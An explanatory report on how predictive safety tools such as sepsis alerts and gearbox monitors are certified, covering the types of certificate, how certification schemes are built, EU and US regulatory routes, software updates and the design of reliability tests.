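# Certification of Predictive Safety Tools: Reliability, Interoperability and What a Certificate Is Worth to Buyers

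## What it means to certify a predictive safety tool

A predictive analytics tool is software that uses patterns learned from data to produce a prediction, score, classification or alert about a particular case. Hospitals use such tools to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Helicopter operators use them to find gearboxes that are about to fail, and schools use them to detect guns in security camera footage. These are safety applications, in which a wrong or missing output can contribute to injury, death or serious damage. Standards bodies, regulators and private certifiers assess some of the tools, and laws and contracts reward buyers who choose one that has passed. No single certificate covers all these tools, so "certified" means different things for different products.

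A hospital that wants a sepsis alert often gets it as part of its electronic health record software. The alert reads vital signs and laboratory results and notifies a nurse when a patient's score crosses a threshold. In the United States, the vendor may truthfully call that software a certified product under a programme launched in 2010 by the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). What can the hospital learn about the alert from that certification?

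Certifying a predictive safety tool means rather little. A hospital that buys certified software in 2027 will not learn from the certificate how many septic patients the alert catches. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) described the certificate as an indication that the technology is "secure and functional", which fairly describes the record software as a whole. But developers choose which criteria to certify against, as ONC's *Certification Process* explains, so two certified products may have passed different tests. From January 2025, developers whose certified software offered a predictive tool also had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These covered who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, its known risks and how well it performed. Developers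 met the requirement by disclosing the figures, good or bad. ONC finalised a rule on 26 October 2026 that eliminates these "model cards", as *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reported. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

### Tools that advise and tools that act

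The sepsis alert is only advisory. A nurse looks at the patient and decides what to do, so the benefit depends on whether the nurse sees the alert in time and believes it. An assessor who tests the software alone measures only part of what protects the patient.

Other tools trigger the protective action themselves, as when a truck brakes because its software has classified a shape ahead as a pedestrian. No person checks the output before the tool acts, so the assessor has to examine the sensor, the software and the brake together, including what happens when one of them fails. Engineers have long experience with such systems. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, cites IEC 61508, a standard for safety-critical software, as an example of structured risk assessment with a good record.

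The same software can be advisory or act on its own. A gun detector is advisory if it sends an image to a guard, but acts on its own if the school connects it to the door locks. The distinction also becomes less clear when staff come to rely on alerts. They may stop checking when there is no alert, and a missed case can then cause harm even though a person was nominally in charge.

### The vocabulary

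Assessors call their work conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines it as demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated. If no stated requirement limits missed cases, a tool can conform fully and still miss most of the cases it is meant to predict.

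Requirements often come from a standard, a document in which interested parties agree on rules or characteristics for repeated use and which a recognised body approves. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two types of standard using the example of a water pipe. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, and leaves the material to the manufacturer. A design standard specifies the gauge of copper and the diameter. For a sepsis alert, a performance standard would set the share of septic patients the alert must catch, while a design standard might set the format in which it reads blood pressure. An alert could fully meet that design standard and still miss every septic patient. Carnahan and Phelps also warn that a standard may not cover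 the characteristic that matters, as when a standard for a coffee pot's cord gives no assurance about the heating element.

Tests and audits provide evidence of whether a product meets a standard. A test determines one or more characteristics of the product by a set procedure. An audit is broader, because the auditor collects records and other information and judges how far they show that the requirements are met. After either one, a reviewer must still weigh the evidence and someone must decide whether the product meets the standard before anyone can issue a certificate of conformity.

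The name of that statement depends on who issues it. It is a self-declaration if it comes from the supplier and a certification if it comes from a third party, which ISO/IEC defines as independent of the supplier and having no interest in the product as a user. An outside consultant who works on the supplier's behalf and under its control still counts as the supplier. A hospital that runs its own trial before buying is a second party. The vocabulary has no term for the statement it might issue, though its trial can be the most relevant evidence the hospital will get. Carnahan and Phelps write that self-declaration generally suits products whose failure would do little harm, or markets where the authorities can punish false declarations and remove bad products.

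Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. It does not cover the products they assess. Regulatory approval is a public authority's decision, under a statute, that a company may sell a product or an operator may use it. In practice, the categories overlap. ONC's certification programme is voluntary, but Medicare's programme for promoting interoperability requires certified software. In the European Union, a manufacturer cannot lawfully sell most medical software until it has been assessed by a "notified body", an organisation that a government has designated for the task.

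The word "validation" can mislead buyers of predictive tools because it has two meanings. Data scientists usually use it to mean measuring a model's predictions against real outcomes. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it means confirming, on the basis of objective evidence, that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. A supplier can therefore correctly call a tool validated in the ISO/IEC sense without having measured its predictions against real outcomes, which is what a clinician would take the word to mean.

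A statement of conformity also carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own, according to a note in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. If the hospital wants a remedy when the alert fails, it has to write one into the purchase contract.

### Who checks whom, and who pays

The organisations that write standards generally do not certify against them. ISO's *Conformity assessment* states that ISO does not provide certification and that those seeking it need an outside certifier. For US health record software, ONC adopts the criteria and approves the test methods, which it develops with NIST. The developer takes its product to an authorised laboratory for testing and, if it passes, to an authorised certifier. The certifier reviews the results, issues the certificate and reports the product to ONC for a public list. Accreditors check that the laboratory and the certifier are fit to do the work.

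| Role | Rules for its own work | Source of its money |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditor | ISO/IEC 17011 | Fees from laboratories and certifiers |
| Test laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Fees from the developer |
| Certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | Fees from the developer |
| Developer | The certification criteria | Sales to hospitals |

The hospital therefore pays for the whole chain through the price of the software, but it hires only the developer. The certifier's client is the company whose product it judges. One firm may also fill two of the roles. SLI Compliance's *ONC ACB Certification Program Manual* (2025) describes a business that is authorised as both a laboratory and a certifier, and that developers hire for both services. Nothing in the ISO/IEC vocabulary forbids this, because it defines independence as freedom from another party's control or authority, and a fee does not count as either. Impartiality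 is a separate requirement, and Carnahan and Phelps stress that a certifier has to keep its decisions free of commercial and financial pressure.

Enforcement falls largely to the accreditors, who also check one another. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies declare their own conformity with ISO/IEC 17011 and are then assessed by staff from similar bodies. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the recognition arrangement that ONC relied on for accreditors of certifiers. It ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and the archived page for its *What is certification?* (2021) now directs readers to a successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. Hospital buyers will rarely investigate these arrangements, but they can ask which accreditor recognised the certifier and for what work, since a body accredited to audit companies may not be accredited to test software.

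### Four kinds of certificate

Vendors put "certified" on their websites for at least four different reasons, and only one of them concerns the product itself.

A product certificate covers a particular product. The closest current example to the sepsis alert is an entry on ONC's Certified Health IT Product List, where each software module has its own number and a page showing its certification status and the criteria it met. The buyer should read that page for the exact version, configuration, use and conditions that the certificate covers. Product certification can cover performance, but if the requirements don't include it, the certificate doesn't establish that the product is accurate. Nor does the certificate provide assurance about functions outside its scope.

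A process certificate covers a defined activity. Luxembourg's GDPR-CARPA scheme, for example, certifies that an organisation's handling of personal data meets European data-protection law. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, discusses the scheme among existing certifications that may be relevant to AI. If a vendor held such a certificate for the patient records used to train its alert model, the hospital would know that the vendor handled the records lawfully, but not whether the model learned anything useful from them.

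A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its work. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, name ISO/IEC 42001 as the first management-system standard for AI. An auditor checks, among other things, that the company has policies for the risks of its AI systems and follows them. The auditor does not measure how well the product works, so a company can pass and still sell a weak sepsis alert. The Schwartz Reisman working group objected that early standards of this type standardise how an organisation makes decisions without settling whether those decisions should serve safety, efficiency or profit. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024), calls for joint certificates that cover both the management system and the product. Existing documents for the product half include ISO/IEC TS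 4213, which Agarwal and Nene list separately as an assessment procedure. It sets out methods for measuring how well a machine-learning system classifies cases.

The last kind of certification covers a person's competence. Carnahan and Phelps cite the National Registry of Food Safety Professionals, which runs an accredited examination for workers in food plants and warehouses. The counterpart for a gearbox monitor would be a certificate for the analyst who reads its output. This certificate is useful when the tool only advises, since a skilled analyst can catch some of its mistakes, but it doesn't include an error rate for the tool.

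There is a serious argument for certifying how software is made, but a quality-system audit is no substitute for estimating how accurate the software's predictions are. CEN-CENELEC report that, under the EU's earlier medical device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to submit their full quality system for assessment. The reasoning was that nobody can test software exhaustively, so the only way to get assurance is to examine how the manufacturer develops it and monitors it after sale. The newer regulations no longer make this mandatory, but CEN-CENELEC know of no manufacturer of software devices that has chosen another route. The argument is persuasive for programming faults, because a fault may appear only with a rare combination of inputs that no tester thought to try. It is much weaker for predictive accuracy, because an assessor can estimate how often an alert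 is right from a suitable sample of patients, without trying every possible input.

### Four measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the event that the tool does not flag. Suppose a hospital uses a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to screen 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have the condition.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
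|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool catches 160 of the 200 patients with the condition and misses 40. It also raises 980 false alerts, because it wrongly flags 10% of the 9,800 patients without the condition. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. In this case it is 160 out of 1,140, or about 14%, so a nurse who answers every alert will find the condition about once in seven visits.

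The general formula shows what drives that figure. With prevalence standing for the share of patients who have the condition,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

If the same tool were used on a ward where 10% of patients have the condition, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, 47% of its alerts would be correct. On a ward where only 0.5% have it, about 4% would be correct. A certifier who reported sensitivity and specificity from one hospital would therefore leave a buyer elsewhere to work out the burden of false alerts from local prevalence. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The tool in the table is correct for 89.8% of patients, while a tool that never raised an alert would protect nobody but be correct for 98%.

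Calibration matters when the tool gives a probability instead of just an alert. If it assigns a 20% risk to each of 500 patients, about 100 of them should turn out to have the condition. If only 50 do, the tool overstates risk in that group by a factor of two, though it may still rank sicker patients above healthier ones. A hospital that sends its rapid-response team to everyone above 20% would then send it to many patients whose true risk is lower.

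A buyer can benefit from a certificate without seeing any of these figures. A compliance credit is any legal, financial or contractual benefit a buyer gets because the tool it uses is certified or approved. For example, a hospital that meets Medicare's requirement by using certified record software gets this credit regardless of how well the software's sepsis alert performs.

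## How a certification scheme is built

A certification scheme is the set of rules for what a certifier assesses, against which requirements, on what evidence, for how long and with what follow-up. The scheme owner, who writes these rules, can be a regulator, an industry association or a certifier. Scheme owners can draw on two international standards. ISO/IEC 17067 describes the parts of a product certification scheme, and ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules for the certifiers that operate it. Neither contains requirements for any particular product, so the scheme owner has to supply them. For example, a hospital can learn from a certificate how many septic patients an alert misses only if the scheme requires someone to count them.

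### What the scheme owner decides

The scheme owner first defines the object of certification and its scope. For a sepsis alert, the object might be the trained model, the model together with its alert threshold, or the whole product, including the message on the nurse's phone. A hospital that lowers the threshold will catch more septic patients and raise more false alerts with the same model. If the scope doesn't specify the threshold, the certificate can't establish how sensitive the alert will be in use.

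The owner then writes the requirements and decides what evidence of compliance the certifier will accept. The owner can allow the developer's own test report, require tests by an independent laboratory, or require only an audit of records. The scheme also needs a pass mark, such as 80% sensitivity on patients the laboratory chose.

ISO/IEC 17065 requires that whoever takes the certification decision did not carry out the evaluation, and it bars the certifier from designing the products it certifies or acting as a consultant to its clients. The remaining decisions are how long the certificate lasts, how the certifier checks the product after certification, what the maker may change, and when the certifier must withdraw the certificate. ISO/IEC 17067 sorts schemes into types mostly by how they follow up after certification.

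| Type | What the certifier examines at the start | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Samples of the product | None |
| 1b | A whole batch | None |
| 2 | Samples of the product | Samples from the market |
| 3 | Samples of the product | Samples from the factory, and the production process |
| 4 | Samples of the product | Samples from factory or market, and the production process |
| 5 | Samples and the maker's management system | Audits, with samples from factory or market |
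| 6 | A service or process | Audits of the service or process |

These types are designed for factory-made products. A smoke detector made in March may differ from the one the laboratory tested in January, so the certifier also tests later units taken from the factory or from shops. Copies of the same software version are identical, so testing more of them reveals nothing. But the version of a predictive tool changes, and so do the patients or machines it is applied to. The nearest equivalent to testing a detector bought in a shop is to measure the tool again at sites that use it.

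### CertAInty: from a legal requirement to a test

CertAInty is a Swiss project in which the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX set out to connect legal requirements to particular tests. Denzel, Brunner and colleagues argue in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* that earlier AI certification programmes describe processes in detail but are vague about how to evaluate a system. The CertAInty team derived objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents. For each objective it specified "means of compliance", which may be a process to follow, a document to produce or a technical method to apply.

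*AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a version with 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Human oversight has 62 of the objectives and reliability has 36, while the heading "safety" has only two. The applicant rates its own system as minimal, limited or high risk. The certifier checks that rating, which determines how rigorous the rest of the evaluation is.

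Denzel and colleagues traced a few objectives down to the most detailed level for a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. The model was trained on a public collection of 25,331 images.

| Step | In the skin-lesion example |
|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Robustness, under the EU's AI Act |
| Objective | Verify the trained model under its intended operating conditions and document the result |
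| Means of compliance | Test on clean images, then with expected disturbances, edge cases and combinations |
| Technical method | Simulate camera noise and changes in brightness, 1,000 times per level for every test image |
| Result | Mean accuracy between 72.6% (slight brightness change) and 67.5% (strong noise and brightness change together) |

The method in the fourth row comes from a catalogue. For reliability alone, the team collected more than 55 metrics and 95 methods from the research literature, then chose 35 metrics and 50 methods for trials based on their relevance, running time, computing requirements and need for information about the model. Such a catalogue is useful to a certifier because it fixes in advance which tests count as evidence. Its weakness is that researchers mostly test new methods on idealised datasets, and Denzel and colleagues concede that very little is known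 about how well the methods suit systems in real use.

CertAInty tells the applicant to choose performance measures, state the expected performance and justify the choice. In the skin-lesion example, Denzel and colleagues give accuracy figures but no target, so the classifier neither passed nor failed. The figures would be hard to judge even with a target, since the 95% interval around the lowest one is plus or minus 35 percentage points and extends past 100%.

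Billeter, Brunner and colleagues did set a goal for their trial in *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*. They trained a model to find seven kinds of construction vehicle in 12,963 photographs of building sites, and "arbitrarily" set the goal at more than 90% precision (the computer-vision name for positive predictive value), averaged over the seven kinds. They trained the model until it passed 90% on the images reserved for tuning. On the separate test images, however, the seven precision figures they list average 87%, so the model missed the goal. Billeter and colleagues don't describe this as a failure and write that target ranges still have to be established.

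Precision was also an odd choice for a safety tool because it doesn't count the objects a model misses. The model found only 62% of the dump trucks and 59% of the mobile cranes in the test images. A scheme that set a pass mark for precision alone would approve a tool that missed two in five cranes, even if sites used it to warn workers of approaching vehicles.

A scheme in Austria makes the pass mark part of the design. The certifier TÜV Austria developed the scheme's catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, and used it in several pilot projects. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) sets out three elements: an exact definition of the cases the tool will face, minimum performance requirements that follow from the risk, and a test of the final model on independent random samples. According to the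 paper, this was the only certificate on the market in 2023 that covered the quality of the finished AI product as well as its development. Deriving the minimum from the risk is difficult because it requires a judgment that a computer scientist at a certification company has no special authority to make. For a sepsis alert, someone has to decide how many false alarms a ward should accept to detect one more case.

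### Certifying the process or the company instead

A scheme owner can avoid setting a pass mark for a tool by certifying the process behind it instead. France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, certifies the processes by which a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains machine-learning functions. LNE developed its standard with a working group of developers, evaluators and users that it set up in 2020. The standard applies to every industry and, because it is so broad, sets no requirements for the AI function itself, as LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* acknowledges. Delaborde (2023), presenting the scheme for LNE, says it is "not meant to certify the AI product itself" but to guarantee correct design.

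An LNE auditor would check that the maker of a sepsis alert has a protocol for evaluating it and uses suitable measures. This check has some value because a maker without such a protocol probably doesn't know how good its alert is. But the maker writes the specification it evaluates the alert against, and a modest specification is easier to meet.

LNE's marketing describes the process certificate less carefully than its standard does. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* describes the certificate as "reliably demonstrating" levels of performance and robustness. Some customers also blur the difference between a certified process and a certified product. In a testimonial on LNE's site, a manager at the road builder Colas is pleased to have certified "notre solution Infracare" ("our Infracare solution"), which is a product, whereas two managers at the bank Crédit Agricole speak more accurately of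 a certified project method.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, applies to the whole organisation. Certifiers who audit against it work under different rules from product certifiers. The British accreditation body UKAS accredits them under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems. LNE also offers ISO/IEC 42001 certification and suggests combining it with LNE's own certificate. Neither certificate covers the accuracy of a product, even when the two are combined.

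In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) examined how much an ISO/IEC 42001 audit reveals about systems that act physically, such as driverless vehicles. They broke the standard into 159 audit questions and answered them for a fictional operator of an autonomous fleet. Just under 90% of the answers conformed. They then scored how mature each practice was, for instance whether the company monitored and improved it, and compared the score with what the risk demanded. Only 34% of the conforming answers reached their "high assurance" category, and other reasonable definitions of the category gave between 22% and 46%. Because the company is fictional, buyers can't use these figures to judge how real certified companies perform, but the figures illustrate how a company could pass nearly every question with practices too weak for the risk involved.

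### Singapore accredits the testers

A scheme that does require product tests needs competent testers, and buyers have few ways of recognising them. In May 2026 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), announced a programme to accredit AI testing firms. It planned to start by the third quarter, according to EDB (2026), the country's economic development agency. The programme has since launched, and on 14 October 2026 IMDA's chief executive named the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026).

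The foundation evaluates a firm's testing competence, track record, capacity to deliver and finances, as Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers particular testing skills, so a firm accredited to test chatbots for leaks of private data may not be accredited to test anything else.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* is not yet much help for most tools that hospitals and factories use to predict harm. It invites firms that test generative AI applications, and gives a starter kit for applications built on large language models as an example of the guidelines it checks against. Measuring the sensitivity of a sepsis score or a gearbox monitor calls for other skills, such as choosing a representative sample of patients. Under the foundation's terms, an accredited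 firm's test also does not cover differences between deployments, risks from connecting the system to other software, or changes made after the test.

### The European route

In the European Union, legislators have made many of the decisions that a scheme owner would otherwise make. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including requirements on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system. An AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emotion recognition. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product law requires a third-party assessment.

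Who carries out the assessment depends on the system. For most uses on the list, Article 43 of the Act lets providers assess themselves. For biometric uses, they need a notified body unless they have applied harmonised standards or official substitutes for them. Makers of regulated products such as medical devices follow the procedure in the law for that product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes clear that adding a high-risk AI component does not automatically send a product to a notified body. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead where product law allows this.

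A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Official Journal publishes its reference, a system that conforms to the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must accept that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. This presumption matters a great deal because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a figure, so any pass mark has to come from the standards or from the provider.

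The harmonised standards for the AI Act are late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By 21 October 2026, they had published one and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). That standard covers the provider's quality management system. It may help a maker of sepsis alerts prove that it is well organised, but it offers no presumption about accuracy.

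Legislators responded by postponing the rules. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The requirements for listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already assess such products may also assess the high-risk AI in them until January 2028, 18 months after the regulation entered into force. This period ends before the product rules apply, so notified bodies that want to continue this work will need to be designated under the AI Act by January 2028.

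The European Union also narrowed what counts as a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or performance don't count, even inside a regulated machine. Suppose two companies sell the same gearbox monitor, one to cut downtime and the other to prevent injuries when a gearbox breaks apart. Only the second would have a safety function. A buyer who relied on the first for safety would be using a tool that its maker never had to assess for that purpose.

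The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets separate rules for machinery from January 2027. Makers of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and of machines with such systems built in, must go to a notified body even if they follow a harmonised standard. Autonomous machines with self-evolving control systems must also keep data on their safety-related decisions for a year, stay within their defined task and movement space, and remain open to correction at all times. The wording leaves room for dispute over models that the maker trains once and then freezes, because they use machine learning but arguably don't evolve.

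The AI Act was originally going to apply to these machines as well. The 2026 amendments moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the Act's annex, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, and a later legal act will bring the AI requirements into machinery law. Until then, manufacturers may use AI Act standards to gain a presumption of conformity under machinery law, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. This helps little for now, because the only published standard covers quality management. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI either, though its essential safety requirements apply in full. A notified body that receives a machine-learning safety function in early 2027 will have to assess it largely without an agreed benchmark.

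### Passing a catalogue without meeting the law

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, a research team in Graz, tried to find out how far a developer can get without those standards. They chose the software from an art installation in which a webcam reads the viewer's expression and the film changes in response. The software was no longer under development, so they rebuilt its model and assessed the copy against a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institute. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire covering six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

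The rebuilt model did not pass at first because its training and test data lacked the information on race and age needed to check whether it worked equally well for different groups. The team adapted the datasets, improved the model and the documentation, and went through the questionnaire again. The system then met the criteria for reliability and fairness, the two dimensions they examined, and was more accurate than before. Technical tests also revealed inconsistent performance that a review of documents could have missed.

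The assessment did not establish legal conformity, and Autischer and colleagues don't claim that it did. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the EU finished the AI Act, and the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard, so passing it creates no presumption of conformity. The team left four of the six dimensions unexamined, some of them for lack of time, although they carried the same medium risk as those it examined. Emotion recognition is also a biometric use, and under Article 43 its provider can't choose self-assessment without harmonised standards. Even with a perfect score on all six dimensions, a commercial provider would still need a notified body once the high-risk rules apply.

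### When the software changes

If a certifier tested version 4.1 of a sepsis alert and the hospital now runs version 4.2, the hospital is using an uncertified product unless the scheme provides otherwise. Most schemes make some provision for updates, because makers release new versions far more often than certifiers can repeat a full evaluation. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, raises the concern that certification standards may also be too static for a field that changes so quickly.

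ISO/IEC 17065 requires the certifier's contract to oblige the client to report, without delay, any change that could affect conformity. The certifier then decides whether to evaluate the product again. This works well enough for a kettle, because the maker knows that a new heating element matters, but the maker of a trained model may honestly think an update is minor and be wrong. For example, retraining a model that produces patient alerts on another year of patients can leave its average accuracy unchanged while making the alerts worse for patients after surgery.

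Under full retesting, the certifier repeats the whole evaluation for version 4.2 and either issues a new certificate or refuses to, so the maker's judgement plays no part. The objections are that retesting is expensive and that slow approval keeps hospitals on the older version when the newer one is better. Automation weakens both. The CertAInty team built a software pipeline that detects any change to the model's code or data, retrains the model and reruns the chosen tests. Either a developer or a certifier could operate it. Fresh test data remains expensive. A maker that can run the same test after every change will eventually tune its model to that test, so the certifier has to withhold the patients' records from makers and replace them from time to time.

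Periodic surveillance leaves some versions unexamined. LNE audits certificate holders after 12 and 24 months and renews the certificate after three years, and agrifoodTEF's *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) of ISO/IEC 42001* describes the same cycle for that standard. This cycle suits a certificate about how a company works, because companies usually change slowly, but it is much less suitable for a product certificate. If the maker of the sepsis alert updates it monthly, eleven new versions could reach patients between one annual audit and the next. However, surveillance can detect deterioration that retesting new versions would miss. Version 4.1 can get worse without any update if a hospital starts to admit different patients or changes how it records blood pressure, and only someone who returns to look at results will notice.

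The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a different approach for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the specific changes the maker intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the changes it describes without a new application.

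For the sepsis alert, a plan might allow retraining on newer records from adult wards if sensitivity stays above 80% on a set test and false alerts don't increase. If version 4.2 is retrained this way and passes, the original authorisation covers it, but if it fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. If version 4.2 extends the alert to children, the plan doesn't cover it however well it performs, and the maker has to apply again. In its guidance, the FDA also asks makers to tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

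The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

The change plan suits predictive tools best of the three approaches because it sets a pass mark for versions that don't exist yet. Its weakness is that the maker runs the tests and the regulator doesn't see the results before release. A private scheme could fix this by having the certifier run the agreed tests on records the maker has never seen. It would still need surveillance to catch tools whose performance drops even though they haven't been changed. In the meantime, a hospital can ask its vendor which version the certificate names, which version is running, and which rule lets the certificate cover the running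 version.

When a certifier finds a failure during follow-up, ISO/IEC 17065 gives it several options short of withdrawal. It can keep the certificate in force on condition of closer surveillance, reduce the scope to exclude the failing version or use, or suspend the certificate while the maker corrects the fault. After a withdrawal, the maker has to stop advertising the product as certified. But the standard doesn't require the certifier to contact the hospitals that bought the product, and withdrawing a certificate doesn't switch off alerts that are already installed. A hospital that wants prompt notice of a suspension needs a contract clause requiring the vendor to report it.

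## How reliability is tested

Reliability is how consistently a tool performs as specified, under stated conditions and for a stated time. If a sepsis alert caught 85% of the septic patients in one hospital's 2024 records, that accuracy figure describes only those patients, that hospital's equipment and that year. A reliability test checks whether the alert performs as well with other patients, in another hospital and at a later date.

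Consistency alone isn't worth much, because a tool can be consistently wrong. Some public swimming pools have cameras that raise an alarm when a body lies still on the pool floor. The introduction to the international standard for these systems, ISO 20380 (*Public swimming pools*, 2017), lists people floating on or just below the surface among the accidents the systems can miss. If a system misses a floating swimmer in every test, its results are consistent but wrong.

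Robustness is the ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions change, for example when a camera lens gets dirty. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), follows an existing quality model in treating robustness as one part of reliability. Calibration is separate from reliability, since a tool that always reports twice a patient's true risk is consistent but miscalibrated. Safety is also separate because it depends on what happens after the output, such as whether anyone is in the staff room to hear an alarm.

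### From a claim to a pass mark

A tester needs a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "Version 4.1, at its factory threshold, flags at least 90% of adults on general wards who develop sepsis." From this, the tester knows which software to install, which patients to include and which result would refute the claim. "The alert predicts sepsis" is too vague to test because it specifies none of these.

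The tester then fixes the operating conditions, which the draft of 24029-3 calls the domain of use. For the sepsis alert, these might include the patients' ages, the types of ward and the laboratory equipment. The draft gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, which puts Austrian speakers outside its domain. Overall performance may also differ from the test result when the inputs are familiar but their proportions change, for example if the designers assumed equal numbers of men and women and 80% of the actual speakers are men. A hospital that treats far more surgical patients than the test hospital has the same problem.

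The tester next needs independent test data. The technical specification TS 4213, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), says that test data should represent the intended use and must not overlap with the training data. The overlap can be subtle, as in TS 4213's example of a model that separates native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of one person appear in both the training and the test data, the model can score well by recognising the voice. Patient records pose the same risk when someone has been in hospital twice, so the tester should split the data by patient, and preferably take the test patients from another hospital.

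TS 4213 also describes "channel effects", which are traces that the collection method leaves in the data. If every cat photograph in a collection is sharp and every dog photograph is blurred, a classifier can learn to detect blur. If the septic patients' blood pressure came from intensive-care monitors and everyone else's from an arm cuff, a sepsis model could learn to recognise the monitor. It would score very well in the test but fail on a ward where every patient's blood pressure is measured with the same type of cuff.

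Doctors also have to decide which patients really had sepsis, and they don't always agree. TS 4213 suggests measuring their agreement, for instance with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. If two experts disagree about one septic patient in ten, no test against their labels can establish 99% sensitivity.

Developers often report a figure from cross-validation, in which they divide one dataset into parts and repeatedly train on most of them and test on the rest. Each round produces a different model, and the developer usually trains the final one on all the data. According to TS 4213, cross-validation therefore doesn't assess the final model. A certifier shouldn't accept a cross-validation figure as evidence about the product a hospital will install.

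The measures depend on the claim. For a safety tool, the obvious ones are sensitivity, the burden of false alerts and how early the warning comes, since a correct alert ten minutes after a doctor has started treatment changes nothing. The tester must also set the pass mark before seeing any results, because a tester who already knows the score can choose a respectable-looking pass mark just below it. The draft of 24029-3 requires this order and calls for a written justification of the pass mark, but leaves the number to the user.

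### How many events a test needs

Suppose a tool's true sensitivity is s and the tester presents n independent events. The chance that the tool catches every one is s multiplied by itself n times, or sⁿ. A tool with exactly 99% sensitivity would catch 100 events in a row 37% of the time, so a perfect score on 100 events is weak evidence of anything better than 99%. The tester wants a run so long that a tool at 99% would rarely survive it. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means no more than 5% of the time:

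0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The tool therefore has to catch 299 events without a miss. To show at least 90% sensitivity, the same calculation gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.90 = 28.4, so 29 events are enough. Dividing three by the miss rate the buyer will tolerate gives approximately the number of events needed.

Allowing a few misses makes the test longer.

| Misses allowed | Events needed to show at least 90% sensitivity | Events needed to show at least 99% sensitivity |
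|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

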